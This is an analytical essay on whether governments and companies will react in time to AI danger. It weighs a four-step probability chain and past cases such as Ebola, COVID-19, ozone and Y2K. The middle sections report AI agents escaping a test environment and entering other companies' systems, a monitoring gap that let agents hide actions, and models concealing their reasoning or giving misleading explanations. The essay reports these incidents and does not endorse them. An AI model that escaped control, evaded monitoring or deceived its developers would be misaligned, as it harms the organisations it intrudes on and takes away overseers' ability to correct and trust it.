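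AI experts who favour strict regulation might likewise give high estimates to promote it, or they might favour it because they think the danger is great. The incentive to exaggerate should be weaker in a survey of thousands than on a committee of fewer than twenty people, and stronger for a famous researcher whose figure will appear in the newspapers. To check whether experts shade their estimates, researchers could ask each of them for two, one for publication and one in confidence. If those who want regulation gave higher figures in public than in private, and those who oppose it gave lower ones, sincere disagreement about the danger couldn't explain the difference.

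## Will society react in time, and would the reaction work?

Expert estimates might move a government or a company to act on AI, but they are probably a minor influence. Whatever prompts it, a successful response requires four steps: the danger becomes visible, people with power take it seriously, they act in time, and their action reduces the risk.

Suppose AI really is dangerous, and a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the danger becomes visible. If it does, she gives an 80% chance that people with power take it seriously. If they do, she gives a 70% chance that they act in time, and if they act in time, a 50% chance that the action works. The chance of an effective response is then

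0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.224

or about 22%, even though she doesn't think any single step is more likely to fail than to succeed. The first three steps come to 45%, which is her chance of a timely response. Sleepwalk bias would mainly affect that 45%. A forecaster can expect people to try hard and still doubt that they will succeed.

Each percentage assumes that the earlier steps have gone well. People act in time in only 45% of all the futures the forecaster considers, including those in which nobody notices anything. If she used 45% instead of 70% for the third step, she would count the earlier failures twice and get 14% instead of 22%.

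The calculation also allows for only one attempt, but a government that ignores the first accident may react to the second. Two independent attempts, each with a 22% chance of working, would give about a 40% chance that at least one works. But real attempts aren't independent, because whatever spoiled the first, such as a president who dislikes regulation, is often still there for the second.

### Does the danger become visible?

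Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence. A fire alarm lets people leave a building without feeling foolish, because everyone knows that the others have heard it too. He expected no event to do the same for AI. Leading researchers had said they would believe the technology was close once they could see how to build it with their current tools, once their own work stopped feeling difficult, or once a machine's intelligence seemed magical to them. Yudkowsky thought the technology would more or less exist by then.

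In a 2023 essay, Matthew Barnett disputes the picture of AI development behind this argument. He expects companies to release increasingly powerful systems over a period of years, which would give researchers time to demonstrate failures and study them. He considers the scenario that Yudkowsky described in a 2011 debate with Robin Hanson very unlikely now. In that scenario, a small team's program, a "brain in a box in a basement", becomes clever enough to rewrite itself, and Yudkowsky expected the rest to take weeks or hours. Society could hardly react, because there would be nothing to see until the end.

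Events so far have favoured Barnett, because people did not need to be experts to understand that something had gone wrong. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and entered the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and four unnamed services. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision).

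But people can only count incidents that somebody caught. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays a report, based on more than two dozen sources, that some unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI concealed how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations. If that is right, people could already miss some of the danger.

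A danger can also be visible only inside a company. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and Consumer Reports, complained to the Senate that companies had not been fully open about loss of control over unreleased models. In their letter (ARI, 2026), the groups ask for mandatory, independent audits. Without such audits, lawmakers depend on the companies to tell them when the first step has happened.

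### Do people with power take it seriously?

Hobbhahn and Schubert disagreed about this step, specifically whether the public would forget AI incidents as quickly as oil spills. Hobbhahn thought it would, because the audience and its incentives would stay the same even as the technology changed. In his story, an incident that causes billions of dollars in damage stays in the news for a few days, until a politician's post or a celebrity's new partner displaces it.

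The incidents of 2026 were milder than the deadly virus in Hobbhahn's story. In November, the law firm Baker Botts noted in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that none of the incidents AI companies had recently disclosed had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. But the incidents weren't forgotten. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that four months after the Hugging Face incident, more than two dozen House members from both parties had formed a caucus on AI safety, which plans to act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction.

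That favours Schubert, at least over a period of months. The test is weaker than it looks, because new incidents kept occurring and people had little chance to forget the old ones. Election results are harder to interpret, because someone who votes against a data centre may be worried about electricity bills rather than extinction. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres.

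Yudkowsky and Soares describe a different way this step could fail, in which each group expects others to respond and none prepares to do so. On their book's website, *Won’t the situation get better once governments get more involved?* describes policymakers in Washington who think the AI companies have their systems under control, and people in the industry who think regulation will fix the problem. Google's chief executive, for example, called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but argued that the higher it gets, the more likely humanity is to rally. He assumed the same link between danger and response as the two-world model. Yudkowsky and Soares object that he was helping to create the danger while leaving the rallying to others. As of August 2025, they saw nothing close to a serious response from governments.

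A year later, many people in the industry had stopped leaving the problem to others, at least in public. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. Within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind appealed for limits again on 30 November.

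David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "regulatory capture", because big companies can absorb the cost of the proposed rules and small ones can't. If he is right, the appeals reflect commercial strategy more than alarm. Actions that cost a company money are better evidence of alarm than essays are. OpenAI wrote in August that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Amodei announced in November that Anthropic would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks.

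The White House was less convinced. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, launching a voluntary accord with AI companies on 29 September, praised the administration's preference for working with them rather than regulating them. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists President Trump's resistance as one of the main obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, alongside competition and profit. The second step therefore depends on who has the power to act. By December, most of the leading developers and many members of Congress had publicly accepted that the danger was serious, but President Trump, who can veto laws, had not shown that he agreed.

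Politicians have a personal reason to care about this risk that is missing from most regulatory questions, because an AI system that killed everyone would kill them too. This could make them act before any large disaster, much as governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had detonated one. But they would have to believe that extinction is possible, and a series of contained incidents may not persuade them.

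### Do they act in time?

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. The comparison is apt because the third step depends on how quickly institutions respond and how quickly dangerous systems arrive. Suppose a binding response takes three years from the first clear warning, and dangerous systems are equally likely to arrive at any time from one to ten years after that warning. The response then has a 78% chance of being in time. If the range is only one to four years, the chance falls to one in three. Using the one-in-three figure in the forecaster's chain halves her total from 22% to 11%, even if politicians are as worried and competent as before.

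Matthew Barnett rejects what he calls the assumption of an inattentive humanity, the idea that society will ignore the risks of AI unless people already worried about them raise the alarm. He thinks substantial regulation will come by default, because people think ahead, often listen to experts and care about not being killed. In 2023 he gave a 60–90% chance that, before 2035, the United States would adopt AI safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. His range can't be used as the chance of a timely response, because rules that took effect in 2034 would make his forecast right but would be too late if the dangerous system arrived in 2031.

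The reactions to the July incident show roughly how fast different institutions move. Later incidents contributed to some of these reactions, so the times below don't measure the response to the July incident alone.

| Reaction | Time since the July incident | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some of its research | Immediate | No |
| The White House and six companies agree an accord | Under three months | No |
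| A federal task force starts work and tells developers to report incidents | About three months | Not established |
| Deadline for the six companies to hire external auditors | Over five months | No |
| Congress passes a frontier AI safety law | None after more than four months | Would be |

Developers were quickest to react, because they can stop their own work without asking anyone, but their pauses were short and partial. Fortune reports that OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer, while smaller ones continued. After another incident in September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves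 new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Competition limits how long any company will wait. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. It still delayed a model nine months later, which suggests that a company's written commitments are a poor guide to whether it will pause. Forecasters therefore can't count on another delay.

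Governments were very active. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October with a 120-day deadline. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December, the companies that had signed the White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a board-level review of their compliance by 31 January 2027. But in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, a column for Axios, VandeHei and Allen (2026) counted no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay.

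A law has become more likely. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development in an emergency, had support from both parties. But the new majority doesn't take over until January, and Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator, called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until next year. Some incoming committee leaders are already defending their jurisdiction against a proposed panel on AI, and a Democratic Congress will need either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

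Governments can delay a law's requirements even after passing it. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay is only indirect evidence about catastrophe, because many of those duties concern ordinary uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and legislators had started work on the delay before the July incident.

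Preparing in advance could make this step much faster. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose that governments build an "off switch" before they agree on whether to use it. (This is Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, not Matthew Barnett.) The switch would be the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor AI development and halt it on demand. In the example above, a government that had already built one might need one year instead of three, and would then be in time even if dangerous systems could arrive within one to four years. In their statement, the employees similarly asked for the option of buying time, and wrote that as of July 2026 the world lacked the tools to do it.

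### Does the action reduce the risk?

Matthew Barnett is less optimistic about this step than about the others. He worries more that governments will rush into badly designed rules than that they will ignore the problem. His example is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998 with strong support from both parties. The law banned bypassing the digital locks on copyrighted material, even when no one was infringing a copyright, and critics say it discouraged cryptography research and left computers less secure. Lawmakers had taken the problem seriously and acted while the internet was young, but they misjudged the technology.

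Barnett nevertheless expects regulators to ask for sensible tests of whether an AI system is deceiving people. They might put a model through a simulation, alter its internal settings and question it again, use a second model as a lie detector, or make many slightly different copies in the hope that an honest one exposes the rest. He doesn't claim that any of these tests is foolproof. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, told Barnett that he didn't expect rules to include any tests that would work on a model skilled at pretending to share its developers' goals. Barnett replied that if deception proves very hard to catch, researchers will collect evidence of the difficulty and regulators will adapt.

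This reply depends on regulators getting several tries and on the problem being solvable with ordinary regulation. Barnett acknowledges that alignment might be so difficult that only an indefinite worldwide pause would help, though he sees no strong evidence for that. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is that difficult, so they expect most of what Barnett would count as a successful response to fail at the last step. Peter Barnett and Scher also call continued light regulation of private companies "extremely unsafe".

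Peter Barnett and Scher describe a scenario that the four-step chain leaves out. Governments could take AI seriously mainly as a source of power, and the United States could start a national project to build advanced systems before anyone else. They think this would carry a high risk of both war and losing control of AI. Because rivalry would drive the project rather than the danger, it wouldn't be a response in the sense used here, but it could take up the attention that a response needs. A forecaster who sees more government involvement should therefore ask what the government is trying to achieve before she lowers her estimate.

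Developers' own measures can already be judged to some extent. OpenAI announced new protocols in August to keep control of its models during training, but a research model still gained limited internet access in September, so the first response was insufficient. During the second pause, OpenAI used AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found before resuming. Barnett hopes institutions will learn this way. But METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes to the weaknesses they had found, so outsiders can't yet say how much safer the systems are.

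Most of the evidence on government measures comes from proposals that have not yet taken effect. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Under this duty, the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Whether such a law would lower the risk depends partly on the state rules it replaces. The coalition that wrote to the Senate asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

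Anthropic's draft bill, as Baker Botts summarises it, would let the government block a model only if officials foresaw a near-term risk that it would cause over $1 billion of damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge. These conditions protect companies from arbitrary bans, but they suit dangers that officials can demonstrate in court, so a model that behaves well whenever anyone tests it would be hard to block.

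Amodei's November proposals go further and would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, so that AI can't speed up its own development unchecked. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the assumption he sees behind the plan, that well-run, moderately cautious companies can make the risk acceptable. He regards even Anthropic's best practices as badly inadequate. He adds that Anthropic has to race to set an example for other companies, which encourages them to race too. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI accept part of the deeper worry. They wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding, and they want limits on how capable AI may become.

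### Faster and hidden dangers

The reactions of 2026 are good evidence that visible AI incidents get attention, and weaker evidence about the later steps. If they lead the forecaster to raise her probability for the first step to 95% and for the second to 90%, her estimate of the chance of an effective response rises from 22% to 30%. Even if she became certain of both, it would reach only 35%, because she would still give a 70% chance to society acting in time and a 50% chance to the action working.

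She might also be wrong to raise the first two steps for every kind of danger. After the July incident, OpenAI was intact, still controlled its models and had staff free to spend weeks on repairs. A system that improved itself within days could do its damage before a task force had met. The pauses of two weeks, 11 days and six weeks were useful because progress still took months. If AI research sped up, pauses would need to begin much sooner after a warning. For a fast danger, the July reaction supports the second step but provides little evidence about the third.

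A hidden danger would lower the first probability in the chain. If a model concealed its goals, the forecaster might give the danger a 30% chance of becoming visible. If it came to light late, she might still give an 80% chance that people would take it seriously, but only a 30% chance that they would act in time, and the same 50% chance that the action would work. The chance of a successful reaction would then be under 4%. These numbers are as hypothetical as the original ones, but past incidents can't rule them out, because the record includes only incidents that somebody detected.

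Concealment would also make a drop in reported incidents harder to interpret. If there are fewer reports in 2027 of agents entering other people's systems, the repairs may have worked, or the agents may have become better at avoiding detection. Matthew Barnett doubts that superficial test results would reassure officials for long. One of the researchers who spoke to Axios was less confident, and expected that models much smarter than people could trick them. External auditors could help distinguish working repairs from better concealment by planting known faults and counting how many the companies' monitoring catches.

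## How past forecasts of disaster fared when institutions could act

The AI incidents of 2026 are too recent to show whether the reactions to them will work. Older dangers are better documented, and people often cite Ebola, the ozone hole and the Y2K bug as disasters that experts predicted but didn't happen. These cases are evidence of sleepwalk bias only if people responded more than the forecasters expected, not if the danger was just smaller than it looked.

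Suppose a forecaster projects P cases of a disease if nobody responds, and A cases actually occur. If C is the number that would have occurred without a response, then

P − A = (P − C) + (C − A)

The difference between the forecast and the actual number of cases combines the forecaster's error about the danger with the number of cases that the response prevented. To separate the two, researchers need to know how many cases there would have been without the response. Nobody can observe that number, so they have to estimate it, often with the same kind of model that produced the forecast.

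### Ebola in West Africa

In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues. The paper projected about 550,000 reported cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. Both figures assumed no extra interventions and no change in how communities behaved, for example at burials, where mourners could catch the disease from the body.

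The team also projected that the epidemic would almost be over by 20 January if health workers and families effectively isolated about 70% of patients by late December. It said the higher projections would become "very unlikely" as the promised measures took effect. The 1.4 million figure was a business-as-usual projection, and the CDC labelled it that way.

By 21 January, Liberia had reported 8,478 cases and Sierra Leone 10,340, according to *West Africa* (2015), a US government fact sheet. The projection of 550,000 reported cases was 29 times their total of 18,818. The 1.4 million figure is 74 times that total, but the two aren't comparable because only the 1.4 million is corrected for underreporting. By the end of the epidemic, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea had reported 28,616 cases, according to CDC's *2014-2016 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa*.

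Nearly all of the error came from Liberia. CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) compares the original projections with the cases reported by 27 December 2014:

| Country | Projected with no added response | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | About 226,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone | About 7,600 | 9,409 |

Sierra Leone had more cases than the model projected without a further response, even though the country responded extensively. If that response prevented any cases, the model must have underestimated how many there would have been without it. The underestimate may have been large. *The impact of control strategies and behavioural changes* (Funk, Ciglenecki and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate that hospital beds averted more than 50,000 cases there.

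The original model projected about 23,000 Ebola cases in Liberia by 31 October 2014, but the country reported 6,525. Figures from Washington and Meltzer (2015), *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, allow a rough estimate of how much of that gap was model error and how much was cases prevented by the response. Washington and Meltzer refitted the model to the actual course of the epidemic, which gave 6,218 cases, then reran it as if nobody had isolated any patients after 23 September. That added 9,097 cases, for a total of about 15,300. If this total is what would have happened without the response, the original model overestimated by about 7,700 cases and the response prevented about 9,100, a little over half of the gap.

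This split could be wrong in either direction. The rerun removed all isolation, whereas the original projection assumed that about 18% of patients would still be isolated, so some of the 9,097 cases were already left out of that projection. On the other hand, the rerun does not account for anything people did before 23 September. The estimate also comes from the model whose accuracy is in question.

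Part of the model error came from assuming that cases would keep doubling at a steady rate. Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2017), in *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*, found that local outbreaks grew more slowly than that from early on, including one in the Guinean district of Guéckédou before any large-scale intervention. They attribute this partly to clustering, because Ebola spreads mainly within families and an infected family soon runs out of people to infect, and partly to people changing their behaviour as they became aware of the disease. The behaviour change was a response to the epidemic, whereas clustering is a feature of how Ebola spreads that the models left out. Chowell and colleagues say the relative importance of such causes is hard to quantify.

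Lofa County in northern Liberia shows how difficult it is to separate the effect of added treatment beds from that of changed behaviour. Ebola transmission there began falling in early August 2014, while the local treatment centre was growing from 10 beds to about 100 and health teams were starting to work with communities. Funk and colleagues estimate that the share of patients who sought care roughly doubled, and that isolation caused each of those patients to infect 62% fewer people. They conclude that beds and behaviour both helped, but don't say how much each contributed. *The Role of Social Mobilization in Controlling Ebola Virus in Lofa County* describes a simulation in which the beds were added but nobody's behaviour changed. Half of its runs produced at least 13,411 reported cases by November, whereas the county had 466 confirmed and probable cases.

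Some forecasts were far too high even though they assumed a strong response, so underestimating the response can't be the whole explanation. *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity* mentions a forecast for Montserrado, the county that contains Liberia's capital. It predicted 170,000 cases at worst and 40,000 if efforts at control increased greatly. Liberia as a whole ended up with 10,678 cases. According to *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak*, another team's weekly forecasts for Liberia were too high even in an "improved" scenario with less transmission.

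Chretien, Riley and George (2015), in *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, reviewed 66 studies and found 22 forecasts that assumed no further response, 18 of which were too high. Forecasts that built in some slowing of growth, by whatever method, had 90% less error. A forecaster can therefore allow for a slowdown without knowing whether treatment centres, frightened villagers or clustering will cause it. This finding is less useful to a health minister who needs to know what would happen if she closed the treatment centres.

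Chowell and colleagues think the dire early estimates of Ebola cases probably spurred the strong international response, which would make them partly self-defeating. But that explanation doesn't fit the timing in Liberia, where weekly cases peaked in mid-September, before the CDC published its projections. *Community trust of government and non-governmental organizations during the 2014-16 Ebola epidemic* reports that most of the country's treatment units were built after cases had begun to fall. The projections may have had more effect in Sierra Leone, where cases peaked in November.

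### COVID-19

*Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), published by a team at Imperial College London on 16 March 2020, projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States from an unmitigated epidemic. This scenario assumed no interventions and no change in people's behaviour, and about 81% of both populations would catch the virus (World Economic Forum, 2020). *Report 9* called such a complete lack of reaction unlikely.

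It also projected that with mitigation, meaning measures to slow the epidemic without stopping it, about 250,000 people would still die in Great Britain and 1.1–1.2 million in the United States, as quoted in *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?* According to the same article, Ferguson repeated death figures on this scale to the press.

The official British count passed 150,000 deaths in January 2022, and the American count passed one million that May. The American total is close to the mitigated projection, but this is partly a coincidence. Governments went well beyond the report's mitigation measures by closing businesses and ordering people to stay at home. They also had vaccines from December 2020 and faced new variants, and the scenario included neither. The outcome therefore doesn't directly test either projection.

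*Report 9* assumed that about 0.9% of infected people would die. An antibody survey of around 100,000 adults, also run by Imperial, later estimated that 6% of adults in England had been infected by mid-July 2020 and that about 0.9% of those infected had died. The report's figure of 510,000 deaths was based on 81% of people being infected. With 6% infected and the same death rate, that figure falls to about 38,000, close to the official count of roughly 40,000 at that point. So the team was right about how deadly an infection was, and almost all of the difference between the report's figure and actual deaths in the first wave came from how many people caught the virus.

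It is less certain that 81% of people would have caught the virus if nobody had reacted. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) estimated that an unmitigated epidemic would cause 250,000–470,000 deaths in the UK. If 250,000 people would have died without a response, the response prevented 100,000 deaths, or 28% of the 360,000 gap between Imperial's projection and the January 2022 count. If 470,000 would have died, it prevented 320,000, or 89% of the gap. Both teams' models could also share a mistake, such as making too little allowance for people who rarely meet anyone, in which case even this range would be too narrow.

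Imperial College London's later paper, *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths*, estimated what the response achieved by comparing recorded deaths in 11 countries up to 4 May 2020 with the deaths its model expected without any measures. This method credits governments with the effect of people staying at home before they were told to. Separating voluntary caution from government measures matters a great deal for judging lockdowns but not for sleepwalk bias, because a forecaster who leaves out voluntary caution underrates human reaction just as much as one who leaves out a law. *The coronavirus response*, a critique of how British policy used models, examines the assumptions behind both *Report 9* and the later estimate.

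### Forecasts about what governments would do

The epidemic models held the response fixed. Other forecasts either were about the response itself or depended on it so closely that it is hard to separate the forecast from the response.

In March 1963, President Kennedy told reporters he was haunted by the feeling that by 1970, "unless we are successful, there may be 10 nuclear powers instead of 4", and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were at most seven in 1975, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its weapons, and India, which had tested a device the year before. Today there are nine. Kennedy was warning of what might happen without a treaty to ban nuclear tests, though people often quote his numbers as a failed prediction. He got a partial ban that August. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, and in the 1970s American pressure helped stop weapons programmes in Taiwan and South Korea.

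The response therefore partly explains why fewer countries built nuclear weapons than forecast. But counts like Kennedy's relied heavily on which countries would be able to build a bomb, and many of those countries may never have wanted one enough to pay for it. Sweden, for example, did years of weapons research and gave up in the 1960s, partly because of the cost. Nobody can say how many nuclear states there would be if the treaties had failed, so it is even less certain here than for Ebola how much of the gap between forecast and outcome came from the response and how much from forecasting error.

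Forecasters instead underestimated the danger to the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy it. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that the world would eventually lose about 16% of its ozone, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2–4%. In 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40%, which no model had predicted.

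Expectations of the response were low too. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled that most observers had thought an international agreement on CFCs would be impossible. Governments nevertheless signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, which required them to halve their use of CFCs. Within five years they had strengthened it to a near-total ban, so even a forecast that they would do exactly what they had promised in 1987 would have been too pessimistic. A NASA simulation later estimated that without regulation, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. Of these cases, this is the strongest evidence for sleepwalk bias, although what we know of people's expectations comes mostly from the memory of a negotiator who had succeeded.

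The Y2K bug came from programs that stored years as two digits and might read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. But Italy, Russia and many small businesses around the world started late and did much less than the United States, and they also had few serious problems. They should have suffered badly if the danger had been as great as the most alarming warnings claimed, so the repairs alone probably don't explain the good outcome.

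Places that did little to fix the Y2K bug are an imperfect comparison, because they relied less on computers and could install software that others had already repaired. The bug was also real, and in Sheffield it caused an unrepaired computer to miscalculate the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Still, forecasters probably overestimated the danger as well as underestimating the repairs. The economist Ed Yardeni gave a 70% chance of a severe global recession, even after allowing for some repairs. His forecast looks bad in hindsight, but one event can't refute it, because events correctly given a 70% chance still fail to happen 30% of the time.

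RCP 8.5, the high-emission climate pathway described earlier, came from the top of the range of scenarios without climate policy, but many researchers and journalists presented it as "business as usual", the path the world would follow unless people acted. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised this in a 2020 *Nature* article, "Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading". The pathway required coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100 and led to nearly 5°C of warming, they wrote, whereas policies already in place put the world on course for about 3°C. They wanted researchers to keep RCP 8.5 for studying extreme risks and to stop calling it the likely result of inaction.

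Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied that year that total emissions since 2005 had matched RCP 8.5 closely, and that it remained useful up to the middle of the century. Both claims can be true, since the pathways differ little in the early years and a great deal by 2100. Hausfather and Peters's point about coal also suggests that some of the world's distance from RCP 8.5 reflects coal that nobody was going to burn, rather than climate policy. (How well experts forecast emissions is a separate matter, because a scenario isn't anyone's prediction.)

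Climate scientists can separate errors about physics from errors about human action. In 2020, Hausfather and three colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature published since 1970. Ten matched the warming that followed, and 14 did once the researchers allowed for differences between assumed and actual greenhouse gas levels. So most of the models were right about the physics, and several of the apparent failures came from wrong guesses about what people would emit. James Hansen's middle scenario from 1988, for example, overestimated warming largely because it assumed too much methane and too many CFCs. CFC levels were lower than it assumed because of the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed to protect the ozone layer rather than to limit warming. So even when a forecast is wrong about human action, we may learn little from the error about how people respond to the danger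 being forecast.

### Warnings that did not bring enough action

Newfoundland's northern cod is the clearest case in which forecasters expected a response to work and it didn't. After Canada took control of the fishery in 1977, it aimed to set annual quotas at about a fifth of the fishable stock. In the early 1980s, official forecasts predicted that catches would rise well above 300,000 tonnes. But government scientists had overestimated how many fish there were, so boats were taking a much larger share under quotas that looked cautious. Inshore fishermen complained that they were catching fewer and smaller fish.

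By 1989 the scientists had recognized their mistake, and the government's own rule implied a quota of about 125,000 tonnes. Ministers set it at 235,000 because they feared job losses. The stock collapsed, and in July 1992 the government closed the fishery, which put about 30,000 people out of work. The later forecasts, unlike the early ones, were right about the danger. But anyone who expected ministers to follow their own rule overestimated the response, which is the opposite of sleepwalk bias.

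Assessments of pandemic preparedness before 2020 had a more mixed record. In September 2019, an international board convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that the world wasn't ready for a fast-moving respiratory virus. A month later, the first Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and the United Kingdom first and second of 195 countries for preparedness. It rated no country fully prepared, but its ranking was a poor guide to which countries would cope best. The index measured governments' resources, such as laboratories and plans, much more than whether leaders would use them well.

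Experts also both underestimated and overestimated the reaction to COVID-19. Most thought a vaccine would take at least a couple of years, but several were ready within one. Many people in biosecurity expected governments to overspend on preventing the next pandemic for a while and then lose interest, but spending was weak from the start in the UK and even weaker in the US. Correcting both forecasts for sleepwalk bias would have improved the first and made the second worse.

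Climate damage continues despite decades of warnings. In 1992, industrialised countries set an aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since 1992. Neither that aim nor RCP 8.5, a high-emissions scenario, would have been an accurate forecast, because countries have done far less to limit emissions than the aim implied but more than RCP 8.5 assumed.

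### What separates the cases

Schubert's list of circumstances in which people are likelier to sleepwalk suggests some features to compare.

| Case | Could people see the harm early? | Time available | Cost of acting | Who had to act | Substitute or repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Yes, once scientists found the hole | Decades | Modest | Governments and a small number of chemical producers | Other gases, within a few years |
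| Y2K | Not yet, but the date was known | Years | High | Every owner of an affected system | Rewritten or new software |
| Nuclear proliferation | Partly, since programmes were secret | Years | Low for states with little need of a bomb | Dozens of governments, under pressure from two superpowers | An ally's protection |
| Ebola | Yes | Weeks | High for bereaved families | Families, governments and aid agencies | Isolation and safe burial |
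| Northern cod | Partly, since total catches stayed high | Years | Tens of thousands of jobs | Mainly one government | Little other work nearby |
| Pandemic preparedness | No | Years | Low | Every government | Not applicable |
| Climate change | Slowly | Decades | High | Every large economy | Clean energy, at first very expensive |

The number of actors doesn't by itself explain which warnings led to effective action, since millions of them made Y2K repairs while a few failed to save the cod. The difference may be whether those who had to act also benefited. A bank that fixed its computers protected itself, whereas a minister who cut the cod quota would have lost votes immediately to preserve fish for later years. Low cost wasn't enough either, since governments neglected pandemic preparedness even though it was cheap compared with a pandemic. Action on ozone was much easier because chemical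 companies had a good substitute and could go on selling refrigerants.

A fast-moving disaster can outpace institutions, but it can also prompt people to act. Meltzer and colleagues estimated that every 30-day delay in isolating Ebola patients would roughly triple the peak number of new cases a day. Institutions were slow by that standard. According to *The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016*, the United Nations met its target of two treatment beds per patient only in January 2015, after the worst had passed in most areas. But fast, visible deaths also gave families an immediate reason to change their behaviour, and nobody has such a reason for a danger expected in 2100. *Ebola and Its Control in Liberia, 2014–2015* lists community efforts among at least six factors in the country's success and says that no single one explains it.

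AI shares features with cases at both ends of the table. A few companies build the most capable systems, just as a few companies made CFCs, and some incidents are easy to see. But a company that stops has no substitute to sell, and most of the benefit of its caution goes to other people, so its position is closer to that of the minister setting the cod quota. These comparisons suggest what to look for, but we can't get a probability from them, because with seven cases and five features, a pattern could easily fit every case by chance.

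### Why these cases aren't a fair sample

These cases were chosen because they are famous, and whether a danger becomes famous depends partly on how it turned out. Y2K is famous because the warnings were widely publicized and little went wrong. If engineers fixed a fault before anyone made a public prediction, there is no forecast to check, even though the response may have been very good. Many warnings that nobody acted on also came to nothing, and hardly anyone remembers them. We don't know how many cases of each kind are missing, so we can't tell which way relying on the famous ones biases our conclusions.

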